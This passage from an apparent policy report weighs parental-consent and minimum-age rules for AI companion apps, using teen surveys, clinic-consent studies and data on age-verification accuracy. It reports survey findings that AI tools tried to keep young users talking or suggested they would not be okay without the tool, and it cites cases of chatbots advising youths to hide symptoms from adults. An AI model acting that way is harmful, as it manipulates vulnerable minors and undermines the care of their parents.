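Signing up for an AI companion can be a "cold" decision, made calmly and without time pressure. A 16-year-old can read about the app, ask a friend and wait until the weekend, and the laboratory results suggest that she would then reason about as well as an adult. Many teenagers will sign up on impulse, although the decision doesn't require it.

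What she is deciding about may change later, though. Herbert and colleagues asked Australian children who had discussed personal things with ChatGPT how soon they had started. Only 9% did so the first time they used it, while 34% had used it a few times first and 35% had used it lots of times. Too few children had used dedicated companions for a similar analysis. If children use companions in the same way, a boy who signs up to talk to an anime character can't easily foresee that he will later tell it about his parents' divorce.

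Deciding to stop for the night is usually a "hot" decision, made when emotions are high. The user may be lonely or in the middle of a story, and the software sometimes makes it harder to leave. In the Australian survey, 8% of young users said an AI tool had tried to keep them talking when they wanted to stop, and 4% said one had suggested they wouldn't be okay without it.

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analyzed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers. Users described guilt, obligation and grief even though they knew they were talking to software. However common these feelings are, a user can evidently understand the product and still find it hard to leave.

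A defender of 18 could reasonably argue that never starting is easier than stopping every night, so someone with better self-control, such as a parent, should have a say at the beginning. But that argument applies nearly as well to a 19-year-old, and nobody on the council proposed that college students ask for permission. A parent's consent also won't end a late-night conversation months later unless the parent keeps supervising.

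Limits built into the product deal with stopping more directly. At the June hearing, the psychologist Dusana Dorjee proposed that social media companies require breaks after seven or ten minutes of scrolling. Allison Gardner, a member of the committee, pointed out that TikTok already asks people whether they want to continue, and said she would just answer yes. For a companion, a setting that closes the app overnight would probably work better than a question. The research on self-control supports keeping such limits on until at least 18, even if a teenager can decide to sign up at 16.

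### Where 13, 16 and 18 come from

The usual minimum age online is 13. It comes from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which the US Congress passed in 1998. The law requires an online service that is aimed at children, or that knows a user is under 13, to get verifiable parental consent before it collects personal information from a child under that age. Many companies avoid this requirement by not allowing children under 13 to have accounts.

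Congress was worried about companies collecting names, addresses and other details from children, not about children becoming attached to software. The age was also a political compromise. Ed Markey, one of the law's sponsors, has since said he wanted a higher one.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, lets young people consent to an online service's use of their data from age 16, but each country may lower the age to as little as 13. Ireland kept 16 and Belgium chose 13, a difference that presumably doesn't reflect how early children mature in each country. Britain also uses 13. For younger children, ITIF explains, services that rely on consent must make reasonable efforts to verify that it comes from someone with parental responsibility. In March 2026 the British government said it was seeking powers to raise Britain's age of consent for data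 use (Parallel Parliament's *“Growing up in the Online World” Consultation* (2026)).

For most of American history, people became adults at 21. During the Vietnam War, many Americans thought it unfair that the government could draft 18-year-olds who could not vote. The 26th Amendment lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, and most states soon lowered the general age of adulthood too. Medical law is less uniform. Hein and colleagues report that minors can make health care decisions from 12 in the Netherlands and 15 in Denmark, while Switzerland and most Canadian provinces assess each young person individually.

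None of these ages came from research on emotional risk, so precedent is a weak argument for 13. It is only a slightly better argument for 18, because parents lose most of their legal authority at that age.

An age limit on accounts also restricts the use of companions more than the use of the services these laws were written for. Ravi Iyer, a University of Southern California researcher who used to work at Meta, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee two weeks after Blakemore's session that an age limit on social media accounts restricts a business relationship, not access to content. A 12-year-old without an account can still watch YouTube. With a companion, the continuing relationship is the product, so a minor who can't have an account loses nearly all of it.

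### How younger and older adolescents use chatbots

If 13-year-olds came to much more harm from chatbots than 17-year-olds, that would be a good reason to set the age above 13, but the survey results conflict. In the American survey of 3,466 teenagers, 13-year-olds reported more harm than older teenagers, although they were about as likely to use chatbots, according to Florida Atlantic University. In the Australian survey, which also included children of 10 to 12, harmful interactions were about equally common at every age.

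Younger adolescents seem somewhat more trusting and enthusiastic. In Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, 13- and 14-year-olds were more likely than 15- to 17-year-olds to trust companions' advice, according to ScienceAlert's *Almost 75% of American teens have used AI companions, study finds*. *Teens, Tech, and Talk*, a study of Snapchat's built-in chatbot, found that younger adolescents were more likely to chat with it and reported more positive emotions. The differences were small, and age was not related to negative emotions. Among the Australian users, 21% of 10- to 12-year-olds had used AI to hang out or chat about their interests, compared with 15% of teenagers.

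There is very little research on whether younger adolescents see chatbots as more human. This could matter a lot, because Nagata and colleagues report that people who see AI as more human tend to be more attached to it. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* mostly cites comparisons between adults of different ages. One study it describes included people aged 13 to 23, who generally couldn't tell AI-written text from human writing, though the older ones were more accurate. But recognizing AI-written text is a different skill from remembering that a friendly character is software. The experiment by Kim and colleagues included no children over 15, so it can't show how 17-year-olds differ.

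Blakemore told the committee that children sometimes find it hard to separate reality from fantasy and might interpret chatbots as having minds and emotions. She presented this as a question for research. She said "We do not really have any evidence" on which chatbot interactions are healthy and which are damaging.

### The same request at 12 and at 17

Suppose a family moves to a new town. The 12-year-old daughter and the 17-year-old son both miss their friends, and each wants an AI companion to talk to in the evenings. The table shows what would happen under different rules. For graduated access, it uses the version described earlier, with steps at 13 and 16.

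| Rule | The 12-year-old | The 17-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Consent until 18 | Must ask a parent | Must ask a parent |
| Consent until 16 | Must ask a parent | Decides alone |
| Consent until 13 | Must ask a parent | Decides alone |
| Consent until 12 | Decides alone | Decides alone |
| Graduated access | Must ask a parent, and gets the strictest safeguards | Decides alone, starts with safeguards on and can loosen some |

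The daughter would need her parents' consent under one of Wartella's two suggested ages but not the other. Research on medical consent suggests that she might understand a careful explanation, but the app probably won't give her one, so 13 is the safer choice. A simple cutoff at 13 would still end her parents' say on her next birthday, years before her self-control matures. Under graduated access, she could sign up by herself at 13, but the app would still close at night.

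Requiring consent until 18 gives the parents a say over their son's use for less than a year. If he is doing well, having to ask them mostly means losing some privacy, but if he is already awake until three every morning, they might be glad of the chance to refuse. A rule ending at 16 would let him sign up on his own. That fits the evidence on calm reasoning, but it would do nothing about the late nights unless the product also had limits.

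Graduated access fits the research better than a single cutoff. *Medical decision-making in children and adolescents* describes decision-making as a skill that grows with age, with some parts maturing much earlier than others. But nobody seems to have tested graduated access with AI companions, and the version in the table has a flaw. If the son can switch off the overnight limit whenever he likes, he will be most tempted to do so at midnight, in the middle of a conversation. The company could keep that limit on until he is 18, or make him wait a day before any change takes effect.

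## Whether asking a parent leads to conversation or secrecy

Unlike an overnight limit, which works whether or not a parent knows about the companion, a consent rule works only through the parent. Its value therefore depends on what a teenager does when she has to ask. Hale and Kraft predicted that the rule would lead to more conversation, while Patton predicted less conversation and more secrecy.

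None of the three gave numbers. To test their predictions, researchers could measure how a consent law changes the share of all minors in each of these groups:

| Share of minors who | Hale and Kraft's prediction | Patton's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| have discussed companions with a parent, whether or not they use one | Rises | Stays level or falls |
| use a companion with consent but have never really discussed it | Stays small | Rises |
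| use a companion without a parent knowing | Falls | Rises |

They could all be right about different families. A 13-year-old who gets on well with her mother may have the conversation Kraft imagines, while another who expects a refusal may give a false age.

### How many young people tell anyone now

The best figures on what young people disclose without a consent rule come from McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*. In November 2025 they invited 1,727 people aged 12 to 21 from a national survey panel, and 1,009 responded. Of these, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier. Among those users, 63.3% had told no one about it, 28.0% had told a friend, and 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. (Some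 had told both a friend and an adult.)

Patton could say that most young people evidently want to keep these conversations private, so many would hide their use or stop if they had to ask a parent. Hale could reply that parents seldom hear about it now, so a rule would have few conversations to replace. Both arguments are fair, because the survey measured how many people stayed silent but not why. Some may have been ashamed or afraid of losing access. Others probably never thought to mention it, just as few people mention what they look up on Google. McBain and colleagues also knew of no comparable study of how many young people tell their parents about ordinary counseling, so it is hard to say whether 63.3% is unusually high.

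The result is less about minors than it first appears. People aged 18 to 21 made up 40.4% of the weighted sample, and 24.1% of them had asked a chatbot for this kind of advice. Their share of the users was therefore

0.404 × 0.241 / 0.192 ≈ 51%

A consent rule would not apply to that half. McBain and colleagues found no significant difference in disclosure between age groups, but only 23 of the users were 12 to 14 and 83 were 15 to 17. The odds that a 15- to 17-year-old had told someone could have been anywhere from about a fifth to more than twice those for a 12- to 14-year-old. The survey also recruited minors through a parent who agreed to it, so it may have missed some of the families in which children hide the most. Because it covered chatbots in general, most of the conversations may have been with products that a rule on companions would not affect.

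### What parents know

In the fall of 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) report in *What parents say about their teen's AI use* that 64% of the teenagers used chatbots, while 51% of the parents thought their teenager did. Most of the gap seems to come from parents who were unsure rather than wrong. Only 18% said their teenager did not use chatbots, and about three in ten weren't sure. If every parent who gave a definite answer was right, about four in ten of the unsure parents had a teenager who used chatbots.

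Many of those parents would learn something new from a consent rule. It is less clear whether they would then discuss it with their child, though just over half of the parents in the Pew survey said they ever talk with their teenager about chatbots. About four in ten said they never had. Similarly, 56% of the 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 surveyed in March 2026 for Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) said a parent had talked to them about using AI safely. But people could answer yes to either question after a single talk, perhaps a year earlier. A study cited by Berkane, Bischops and colleagues at Boston Children's Hospital found that only about a fifth of parents had discussed appropriate AI use with their child in the previous six months.

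Children often stay silent when something goes wrong. Common Sense Media found that 17% of the children who used chatbots had seen something they felt was not OK or not meant for their age. Only 33% of those children told a trusted adult about the latest incident, and 53% did not. A child who uses a companion in secret has another reason to say nothing, because reporting the incident means admitting to using the companion. If Patton is right about secrecy, this may be the most serious harm it causes.

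Parents may also worry about the wrong uses. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,489 posts from Reddit forums for teenagers with 139 from forums for parents, all about young people's use of AI for company or support. Sexual content came up as a risk in 47% of the parents' posts and 6% of the teenagers'. Emotional support came up as a benefit in 5% of the parents' posts and 27% of the teenagers'. The two groups mentioned attachment and dependence about equally often.

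Berkane and colleagues attribute the pattern to what parents can notice. A parent can notice hours of nightly chatting without reading the messages, and sexual messages stand out in the log. A girl complaining to a chatbot about a fight with her friend gives a parent neither sign. This explanation is plausible, but the parents and teenagers came from different families, and a parent who has just found sexual messages is much more likely to post than one who has found nothing.

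If the explanation is right, parents would learn from a consent rule that their child has a companion, but not what the child uses it for. They would still have to ask. Of the parents' posts, 39% described restricting use and 37% described supervising it, while only 3% (about four posts) described using the companion with the child.

Many parents would also refuse. In the Pew survey, fewer than a third of parents were comfortable with their teenager having casual conversations with a chatbot, and only 18% were comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support or advice from one. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 12% of teenagers had used chatbots for such support. A teenager who expects a refusal has little reason to ask honestly. She might say she wants the app for stories. Her parent's agreement would still count as consent, but a false reason would be a poor start to the healthy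 conversation Hale predicted.

### When teenagers needed a parent's involvement to get health care

Nobody seems to have measured what a consent rule does to companion use, so the nearest evidence comes from clinics. Reddy and colleagues (2002), in *Effect of mandatory parental notification on adolescent girls' use of sexual health care services*, surveyed 950 girls under 18 at all 33 Planned Parenthood family planning clinics in Wisconsin. Asked what they would do if the clinic had to tell their parents they were seeking prescription contraceptives, 59% said they would stop using all or some of the clinic's sexual health services, or delay testing or treatment for sexually transmitted diseases.

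Eleven percent would have stopped or delayed that testing or treatment, even though the survey made clear that the clinic would notify parents only about contraceptives. Requiring consent for companions could similarly deter minors from using services that don't require it. A 14-year-old who hears that "AI needs your parents' permission now" may also avoid a crisis chatbot that the law exempts.

A later study's results seem more reassuring. In 2003 and 2004 the Guttmacher Institute, a research organization that supports access to contraception and abortion, surveyed girls at 79 clinics across the country. Most had parents who knew they were there. Of the girls surveyed, 59% said they would still go to a clinic for prescription contraceptives if the law required it to notify their parents. This is compatible with the 59% that Reddy and colleagues found, because their figure included girls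 who would only delay a test, while the later study asked where girls would get contraceptives. The best predictor of still going was having parents who already knew. A consent rule for AI companions may likewise be easiest for the families that least need it, because the parents already know what their children are using.

Both studies recorded what girls said they would do, and people are often wrong about that. *Confidential Reproductive Health Services for Minors* (Jones and Boonstra, 2004), a review of earlier research, describes two cases in which the rules changed. Connecticut stopped requiring a parent's consent for HIV tests in October 1992. Over the next year, the number of tests among minors rose by 104%, while testing fell among 18- to 22-year-olds, whom the change did not affect. In 1998, McHenry County in Illinois began requiring parental consent for prescription contraceptives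 at its only public health clinic. Over the next two years, the proportion of births to women under 19 rose there and fell in similar counties nearby. The Connecticut result is more convincing because the change was large and the older group is a good check on other explanations. McHenry is a single county, and births depend on many things besides consent rules.

Jones and Boonstra also describe the closest thing to a test of Hale's prediction, a study that followed girls under 18 after their first visit to a family planning clinic. The share who said their mothers knew about the visit rose from 41% at first to 58% after six months and 72% after 15 months. The share who usually talked with their mothers about sex and birth control stayed between 37% and 39% throughout, so the mothers' knowledge apparently didn't lead to more talk. The test is imperfect because some mothers worked it out for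 themselves and no law made the girls ask for consent, which would at least have forced one exchange.

Some evidence supports Hale too. In surveys from the late 1970s, 9% to 18% of girls said they would keep going to the clinic under mandatory notification even though their parents did not yet know. Those parents would have found out, and some would presumably have talked with their daughters about it.

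The clinic studies support some predictions about AI companions better than others. They are fairly good evidence that some teenagers will give up something they want rather than involve a parent. Age also matters. *Confidentiality Issues and Use of Sexually Transmitted Disease Services* reports that 22.6% of sexually experienced 15- to 17-year-olds would not seek sexual health care because their parents might find out, compared with 5.4% of 23- to 25-year-olds on a parent's insurance plan.

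HIV testing in 1992 carried a stigma that chatting with an anime character does not, so fewer minors would probably be afraid to ask a parent about a companion. Those who were afraid could also get around the rule more easily, since a clinic can turn a minor away while an app may rely only on the age she enters. A consent rule for companions would therefore probably lead fewer minors to go without, and more to hide their use, than the rule at the clinics did.

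The comparison is weakest on harm, because missing an HIV test or going a month without contraception has well-understood dangers, while a month without an AI companion may do a teenager no harm, or even some good. Someone could accept all the figures from Wisconsin and Connecticut and still support the council's rule, on the ground that deterring minors from using companions is part of its purpose.

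### Restriction and conversation at home

Researchers on children's media use distinguish between parents who restrict it, parents who monitor it, and parents who discuss it (active mediation). *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that all three approaches have limited effectiveness with digital media, so it doesn't offer Patton clear evidence that discussion works best.

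It is more definite about surveillance, which it says can damage trust and hold back a teenager's independence. In one study it cites, 76% of children's reviews of parental control apps gave one star, and the children said the apps had hurt their relationship with their parents. Those ratings exaggerate the problem, because children who don't mind such an app, or are secretly glad of it, seldom review it.

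The evidence against surveillance is only weak evidence against requiring consent. A parent can approve a companion without reading any of the conversations, which would be less intrusive than the monitoring software many families already use. A parent can also refuse with almost no discussion. The law would require that parents be asked, but how they respond probably affects trust more. Children and Screens advises parents to talk often about why their children use AI, to listen without judgment and not to rely on parental controls. Hale and Patton could both endorse that advice, but they disagree about whether a legal requirement makes parents more likely to follow it.

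### Minors who cannot safely ask

For some minors, including those Patton had in mind, the conversation could be dangerous. A 15-year-old whose parents would throw him out for being gay can't risk being asked why he needs someone to talk to. Neither can a girl who wants advice about her violent father when he is the one who has to consent.

Many LGBTQ+ young people seem to use chatbots for support. The Trevor Project is a nonprofit that works to prevent suicide among them, and its *Latest Research* reports that 40% of participants in one study had used a chatbot for mental health support. That is about twice the rate McBain and colleagues found, but the participants were 13 to 24, so many were adults. In its separate national survey of more than 16,000 people of the same ages, 44% of those who had wanted mental health care in the past year could not get it.

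Young people without support at home are also more likely to use AI for their mental health. The Jed Foundation's *AI Can Be A Bridge To Care* describes a survey of more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24, 12% of whom had used generative AI for this purpose. Those whose caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, or who did not know professional help was possible, were two to three times as likely to have done so. Of the users, 65% said they turned to AI because they had no one they trusted to confide in. A parental consent rule would require the minors among them to confide in a parent first.

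It is less certain that they would lose anything valuable. Half of the users in that survey felt neutral or negative about the support they got, and one in three wished they had not used AI for it. By contrast, McBain and colleagues found that 91.7% of users considered the advice helpful, but most of those people (66.7% of all users) called it only "somewhat" helpful, so both results could describe a lukewarm experience. About a third of the users in the Jed Foundation's survey had relied on AI as their only support, and they were the most likely to be disappointed.

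Trials with marginalized teenagers are rare and small. *Artificial intelligence and immersive technologies for LGBTQ+ youth* describes one in which 20 rural LGBTQ+ teenagers spent a week using REALbot, a chatbot developed for them. They liked it and sent a median of 30 messages, but their isolation and symptoms of depression did not change significantly. In such a small, short trial, the researchers could easily have missed a real benefit. REALbot is also a purpose-built program rather than a companion like Replika.

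The same minors may also be the easiest to harm. In a Jed Foundation survey of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17, those who used AI when distressed were more likely to report poor mental health and a history of suicidal thoughts. According to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), Kayla Anderson, who leads the foundation's research, said the data could not show whether AI was contributing to the distress. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, said preliminary data suggest that distress and AI use may each contribute to the other.

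Supporters of consent can add that a companion hidden from parents isn't really private, because a company still holds the conversations. The dispute over selling Character.AI's user data shows how little control teenagers have over where those conversations go. In Common Sense Media's survey, 71% of children knew or guessed that a chatbot might use what they type for training. The companion may also be unsafe. The Jed Foundation says there are documented cases of chatbots advising young people on how to hide their symptoms from adults.

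These are strong objections to treating a companion as a refuge, but they don't solve the problem for the boy who can't come out. He might reasonably prefer a small chance that a stranger will someday read his messages to a large chance that his parents will learn about them tonight. He needs a confidential, competently run service, which a consent law would not provide.

Legislators could make exceptions to parental consent. Jones and Boonstra report that every state let most minors consent to testing and treatment for sexually transmitted diseases, and that some states let sufficiently mature minors consent to medical treatment on their own. A companion law could similarly accept permission from a school counselor or a doctor. That would help some teenagers with hostile parents, but not those who also have no counselor. Free and confidential human support would help them more than an exception.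 The Trevor Project found that LGBTQ+ young people with high family support had 45% lower odds of suicidal thoughts. That is a good argument for helping families talk, although the young people who already have such support are also the ones who find it easy to ask.

### A study that could decide between the predictions

Connecticut offers a model. Researchers could survey minors shortly before a state's consent law takes effect and again a year later, and do the same in a similar state without one. For each group in the table at the start, the effect of the law would be

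effect = (after − before, in the state with the law) − (after − before, in the other state)

The second part removes changes that would have happened anyway, such as companions becoming more popular. Surveying 18- and 19-year-olds in both states would be another check, because the law would not apply to them.

The researchers should question a parent and a child from each family separately. If the child uses a companion but the parent thinks they don't, the use is hidden. If the parent knows, each can say whether they discussed it, for how long and what changed. Many parents will remember a conversation that the child doesn't, so it would be sensible to count one only if the child reports it too. The survey would also need to cover ChatGPT and other general-purpose chatbots, or minors who switched to those would look as if they had stopped using companions.

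The groups in the table are shares of all minors because the share of *users* who hide their use is a misleading measure of secrecy. It can rise even when fewer children have a secret companion. Suppose that 100 of a school's pupils have companions and 60 hide them. After the law takes effect, 50 pupils have one and 35 hide it. The share of users who hide their companion has risen from 60% to 70%, which seems to support Patton, but 25 fewer children have a secret companion.

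The numbers are manageable. Suppose that 10% of minors use a companion secretly and the law raises this to 13%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the researchers would need about

n = 7.84 × (3 × 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.13 × 0.87) / 0.03² ≈ 3,300

minors in each of the four surveys, or about 13,000 altogether. The real number would be somewhat higher if they recruited whole schools, because classmates tend to resemble each other. They would also have to recruit extra LGBTQ+ teenagers and others who may be unable to ask a parent, since an average could hide a large loss for a small group.

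The main obstacle is that researchers usually need a parent's permission to survey minors, and the children with the most to hide are the least likely to join a study that contacts their parents first. Ethics committees can sometimes waive that requirement for anonymous, low-risk surveys, so researchers could run a school survey without parental permission alongside the paired one. If the school survey found much more secret use, the difference would give a rough idea of how many children the paired survey had missed.

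## How consent and age would be checked

Whether a consent law leads to conversation or secrecy, companies would first have to carry it out, and the council left open how. A working rule would need five steps:

1. The company finds out that a user is a minor.
2. It identifies one of the minor's parents.
3. It tells the parent what the companion does and what could go wrong.
4. It records the parent's decision.
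5. It lets the parent reverse the decision later.

The first two are the hardest, and a determined teenager can interfere with both.

### Finding out who is a minor

The cheapest method is self-declaration, in which users enter their date of birth. It collects very little data, but it stops only users who answer honestly. Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, warned in a guide to Character.AI that users can easily enter a fake age. The false age also stays on the account, so a 10-year-old who claims to be 13 will be listed as 18 when she is 15.

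Companies can also estimate age from behavior. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists some of the signals its system uses, including the general topics people talk about, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. Users don't have to do anything, but the system needs some history to work from, and a consent rule would require knowing a user's age before the first conversation. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the company applies the safer settings when it isn't confident about someone's age. A consent rule could likewise treat users of uncertain age as minors, but many new adult users would then have to prove their age.

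Software can estimate a user's age from a live selfie at sign-up, without identifying them. Identity documents are more precise. The user uploads a passport or driver's license, and the service checks the date of birth and compares the photo with a selfie, so a borrowed license isn't enough.

An app store or device can also supply the age. Discord, a chat platform, lets iPhone users confirm their age group by having Apple share an age range without the exact birth date. ITIF's child flag would work similarly. But the signal is only as accurate as the account information, so a child using a parent's old tablet may be identified as an adult.

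### How often the checks are wrong

The best-known error rate for a major chatbot comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported, according to Sherwood News, that OpenAI's age estimation system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. At that rate, about 120 of 1,000 users aged 16 and 17 would pass as adults. The true number would probably be higher, because the 12% covers all minors and 17-year-olds are harder to tell from adults than 13-year-olds are. OpenAI may have improved the system since.

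Age checks can also mistake adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version, but a published error rate for 18- and 19-year-olds is hard to find. The nearest figure comes from the Age Assurance Technology Trial, which the Australian government funded before it set a minimum age of 16 for social media. About 8.5% of 16-year-olds wrongly failed an age check, according to a brief summary in Particle.news' *Australia's Age-Check Report Backs Under-16 Social Media Ban*. If 18- and 19-year-olds failed at the same rate with a limit of 18, the check would wrongly stop about 85 of every 1,000. This is a rough guess because it applies a result for one age limit to another.

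A company can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Suppose that face estimates are right on average, with errors that follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation of two years. The chance that someone of age a passes a check set at age T is then

P(pass) = 1 − Φ((T − a) / 2)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. Averaging over each age group gives these results:

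| The software must estimate an age of at least | 16- and 17-year-olds who pass, of 1,000 | 18- and 19-year-olds stopped, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 316 | 316 |
| 20 | 75 | 684 |
| 25 | Fewer than 1 | 998 |

Shops that sell alcohol use the last approach when they ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested software this way. In results that Biometric Update reported in October 2024, the best program had a false-positive rate of 2.4%, meaning it judged about 24 of every 1,000 minors to be at least 25. The bell curve predicts fewer than one, so real software must make large mistakes more often than the simple model assumes. Nearly every 18-year-old would still need to show a document.

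Combining checks can help, as the Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part F* explains, but the order matters. ChatGPT offers a selfie or document check to people it has already classified as possible minors. This lets adults correct a wrong classification, but the 120 minors who passed the first check never see the second. If the other 880 all took a selfie and 5% looked like adults, another 44 would pass, for a total of 164. OpenAI also stops running age prediction on an account once the user verifies their age, so a 15-year-old who gets through once may not face another check.

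The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part A* is fairly optimistic about age checks. The trial's evaluators found no substantial technological limitation that would prevent them, but also no single method that suited every use or was sure to work. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, objected that there were "significant gaps and margins of error". The two conclusions are compatible, because a check that misses one minor in eight could be good enough for deciding who gets extra safeguards by default and still be a weak way to enforce a ban.

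### Identifying a parent

The American privacy law for children under 13 already requires verifiable parental consent. The Federal Trade Commission updated the accepted methods (FTC, 2025), and the new rule is in effect, according to Koley Jessen's *FTC’s Strengthened Children’s Online Privacy Rules Now in Effect*. None of the methods was designed for 16-year-olds, who are better than small children at getting around them.

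| Method | What it shows | How a 16-year-old might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed form | Someone signed it | Sign it himself |
| Payment card, with a notice to the account holder | Someone can use the card | Use his own debit card |
| Phone or video call with trained staff | The caller seems to be an adult | Ask an older friend to call |
| Questions drawn from records about the parent | Someone knows a particular adult's details | Answer them himself |
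| Face matched to a government ID | An adult's face matches the document | Ask an adult brother |
| "Text plus", a text message and a further confirmation | Someone controls that phone number | Give a friend's number |

The last three were new. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025) explains that a service may use text plus only if it does not disclose the child's data to third parties, and that it must delete the images from a face match immediately. The questions have to be hard enough that a child under 13 couldn't answer them. A 16-year-old is much more likely to know his mother's previous address or her old car, so a rule covering minors up to 18 would need harder questions, which some parents would also fail.

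Even a perfect face match proves only that the person is the adult on the card, because a driver's license doesn't list the holder's children. Requiring the same surname and address would exclude many divorced parents while accepting an older sister. A birth certificate names the parents but not who has custody now, and few families would want to send one to an app. Frankfurt Kurnit, another law firm, describes a proposal to estimate the parent's age from a face instead. The FTC turned it down in 2024 but left open a later application. That method would show even less, since any adult could pass.

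Proof of parenthood may be too high a standard, however. American law requires a method reasonably likely to reach the parent, given the technology available. The adult who set up a child's phone, pays the bill and approves purchases is usually a parent or guardian, so approval through the phone's family account would be decent evidence of parental consent at little cost. The account could also record the decision and let the parent change it later. This method would miss children who use a web browser or whose phone isn't registered as a child's.

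### Informing the parent and allowing a change of mind

The notice required for younger children mainly covers data. Loeb & Loeb explain that a service must tell parents how it will use the data, who will receive it and why, and must get separate consent for disclosures that are not integral to the service, such as those for AI training. A parent deciding about a companion also needs to know whether the characters can be romantic, what the software remembers and what happens if the child mentions suicide. The original consent shouldn't cover a romantic mode that the company adds later.

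Withdrawing consent is easy to program, but it could be hard on the child. A girl who has talked to the same character every night for a year could lose it because of one argument with her father. When Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors in 2025, it first limited them to two hours a day and then lowered the limit over several weeks, according to Fortune (2025). A consent rule could also end access gradually, except where the companion is dangerous. Legislators would also have to decide what happens when one parent agrees and the other refuses.

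### What companies do now

Character.AI banned minors from one activity but still let them make videos and stories with its characters. Parents cannot waive the restriction. To enforce it, the company began estimating users' ages from their behavior. A user classified as a minor could take a selfie to prove otherwise, then show an ID if the selfie was inconclusive. The checks were available only in the United States at first, according to PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site. ParentsTogether, a campaign group, later complained that the company did not verify the ages of new users who registered as adults, so children could lie about their age.

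The company also has a much weaker tool, Parental Insights, which sends parents reports on a teenager's activity. According to THE Journal's *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (2025), the teenager decides whether to turn it on but needs the parent's confirmation to turn it off. This is almost the reverse of parental consent, because the minor makes the first decision.

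Character.AI's future was uncertain for much of the fall of 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said the platform would keep running during the bankruptcy but would shut down if no suitable buyer appeared. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the consumer platform on December 2 with a bid of over $32 million. Colin Adams, the chief executive, said the new owner was committed to upholding safety standards. The restriction on minors began as a company policy, so a new owner could relax it where no law requires it.

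OpenAI made larger changes in 2026, when it began rolling out age prediction in January and launched ChatGPT for Teens in August. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17, or whom the system estimates to be under 18, is automatically placed in the teen version. Under OpenAI's rules, the chatbot should not use romantic language with minors, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. These safeguards apply by default, whether or not a parent knows that the account exists.

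Parents can add controls by linking their account to the teenager's. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that the person invited has to accept, and that either side can end the link at any time. While the accounts are linked, a parent can turn features off, block access during chosen "quiet hours" and receive alerts about some serious dangers, but cannot read the conversations. Quiet hours are off by default. A teenager can get around them by unlinking the accounts at night, when the parent may be asleep and miss OpenAI's notification. Under a consent rule, unlinking would have to suspend the account until a parent agreed again.

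Meta has come closest to the council's proposal. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had a new version with parental controls, but would leave its general-purpose assistant available to them. By August it had adopted the parental-approval rule that Ambrose praised. That rule is a form of consent, but its strength depends on how Meta decides who counts as a parent. *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Meta also agreed in August to broader changes for minors on its social networks.

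| Measure | Type | What happens if the parent does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI's end to open-ended chat | Ban | The minor has no open-ended chat |
| Character.AI's Parental Insights | Parental control | The minor's access does not change |
| ChatGPT for Teens | Default safeguards | The minor gets the protected version |
| ChatGPT's linked accounts | Parental controls | The minor gets the protected version, without quiet hours |
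| Meta's rule for AI characters | Parental consent | The minor cannot use the characters |

### How many parents use the tools

The last column matters because most parents seem to do nothing. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Common Sense Media specialists Torney and Radesky argue that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. They also ask how many parents and teenagers have linked their ChatGPT accounts, a figure OpenAI had not disclosed.

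Only roughly 2% of American teenagers on Snapchat had linked their accounts to a parent's, according to figures its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, gave a Senate hearing in January 2024. He said about 400,000 teenagers had done so, out of about 20 million on the app.

The possibility that parents will ignore optional controls is a fairly good argument for requiring consent instead. A child can use a companion if a parent never sets up the controls, but not if the parent never answers a consent request. More parents would probably answer a request than set up controls, because teenagers who want an app have a reason to keep asking, while few ask their parents to turn on monitoring. But if many parents never answered, a consent rule would work much like a ban for the minors who obeyed it.

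### Evasion in Australia

Australia has a stricter rule for social media. Since December 10, 2025, the largest platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts, even with a parent's permission. In January 2026 the government said that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. The rule clearly had an effect, but the number of children kept off the platforms may be much lower, because one child can have several accounts or open a new one the next day.

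LifeLab, a health education program at the University of Southampton, collected testimony about evading age checks from young people, including some in Australia. They described ways around face checks, accounts shared with family members, and parents who provided their own ID for a child. LifeLab opposes a blanket ban. The testimony shows how children evade the checks but not how many do.

A consent rule should lead to less evasion through parents lending their ID, because most of those parents could simply consent. Evasion by switching apps could be worse with companions than with social media. A teenager joins Instagram largely because her friends are there, and she loses that if she moves to an obscure app. She doesn't need her friends on a companion app, so she loses much less by switching to a smaller one or a general-purpose chatbot.

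### The privacy cost of checking everyone

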